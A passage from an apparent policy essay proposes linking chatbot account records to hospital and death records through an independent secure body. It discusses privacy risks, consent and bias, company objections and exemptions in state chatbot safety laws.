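Chat logs can contain things that people have told nobody else, so releasing them would be a serious intrusion. Removing names isn't enough, because someone who describes a divorce, a job and a small town may be easy to identify. Even a table can expose a person if it shows one suicide attempt among 15-year-old girls in a particular district.

Most of the studies in question don't need the text of conversations. Researchers could link records in a secure setting:

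1. The company sends an independent body its users' identifying details, dates of use and model versions, without any messages.
2. That body matches the accounts to hospital and death records, then replaces names with random codes.
3. Approved researchers analyse the coded data on the body's computers and can't download them.
4. Staff check every table before release and remove small counts.

Health researchers already link records. The British study that used flu vaccination as a negative control drew on general practice, hospital and death records for people aged 66 and over. Chatbot accounts would be harder to match to such records because some people use false names, share accounts or never sign in. Users should also be able to refuse, and if people who have had a breakdown refuse more often, a chatbot study will miss cases. Investigators should report how many accounts they couldn't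 match and how many users refused, by age and amount of use.

Companies have commercial reasons to object too. Detailed user counts could help rivals, and evidence of harm could be used in lawsuits. Publishing rounded figures after a few months' delay would make them less useful to rivals, and a regulator could see the exact figures in confidence. The legal risk is harder to avoid, because a company that looks carefully for harm will probably find more of it than a company that doesn't. If every large developer had to measure the same events in the same way, companies would gain less by not looking.

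Exemptions would weaken a reporting rule. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, cites a finding that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. A rule limited to those chatbots would leave out most of the people investigators need to study.
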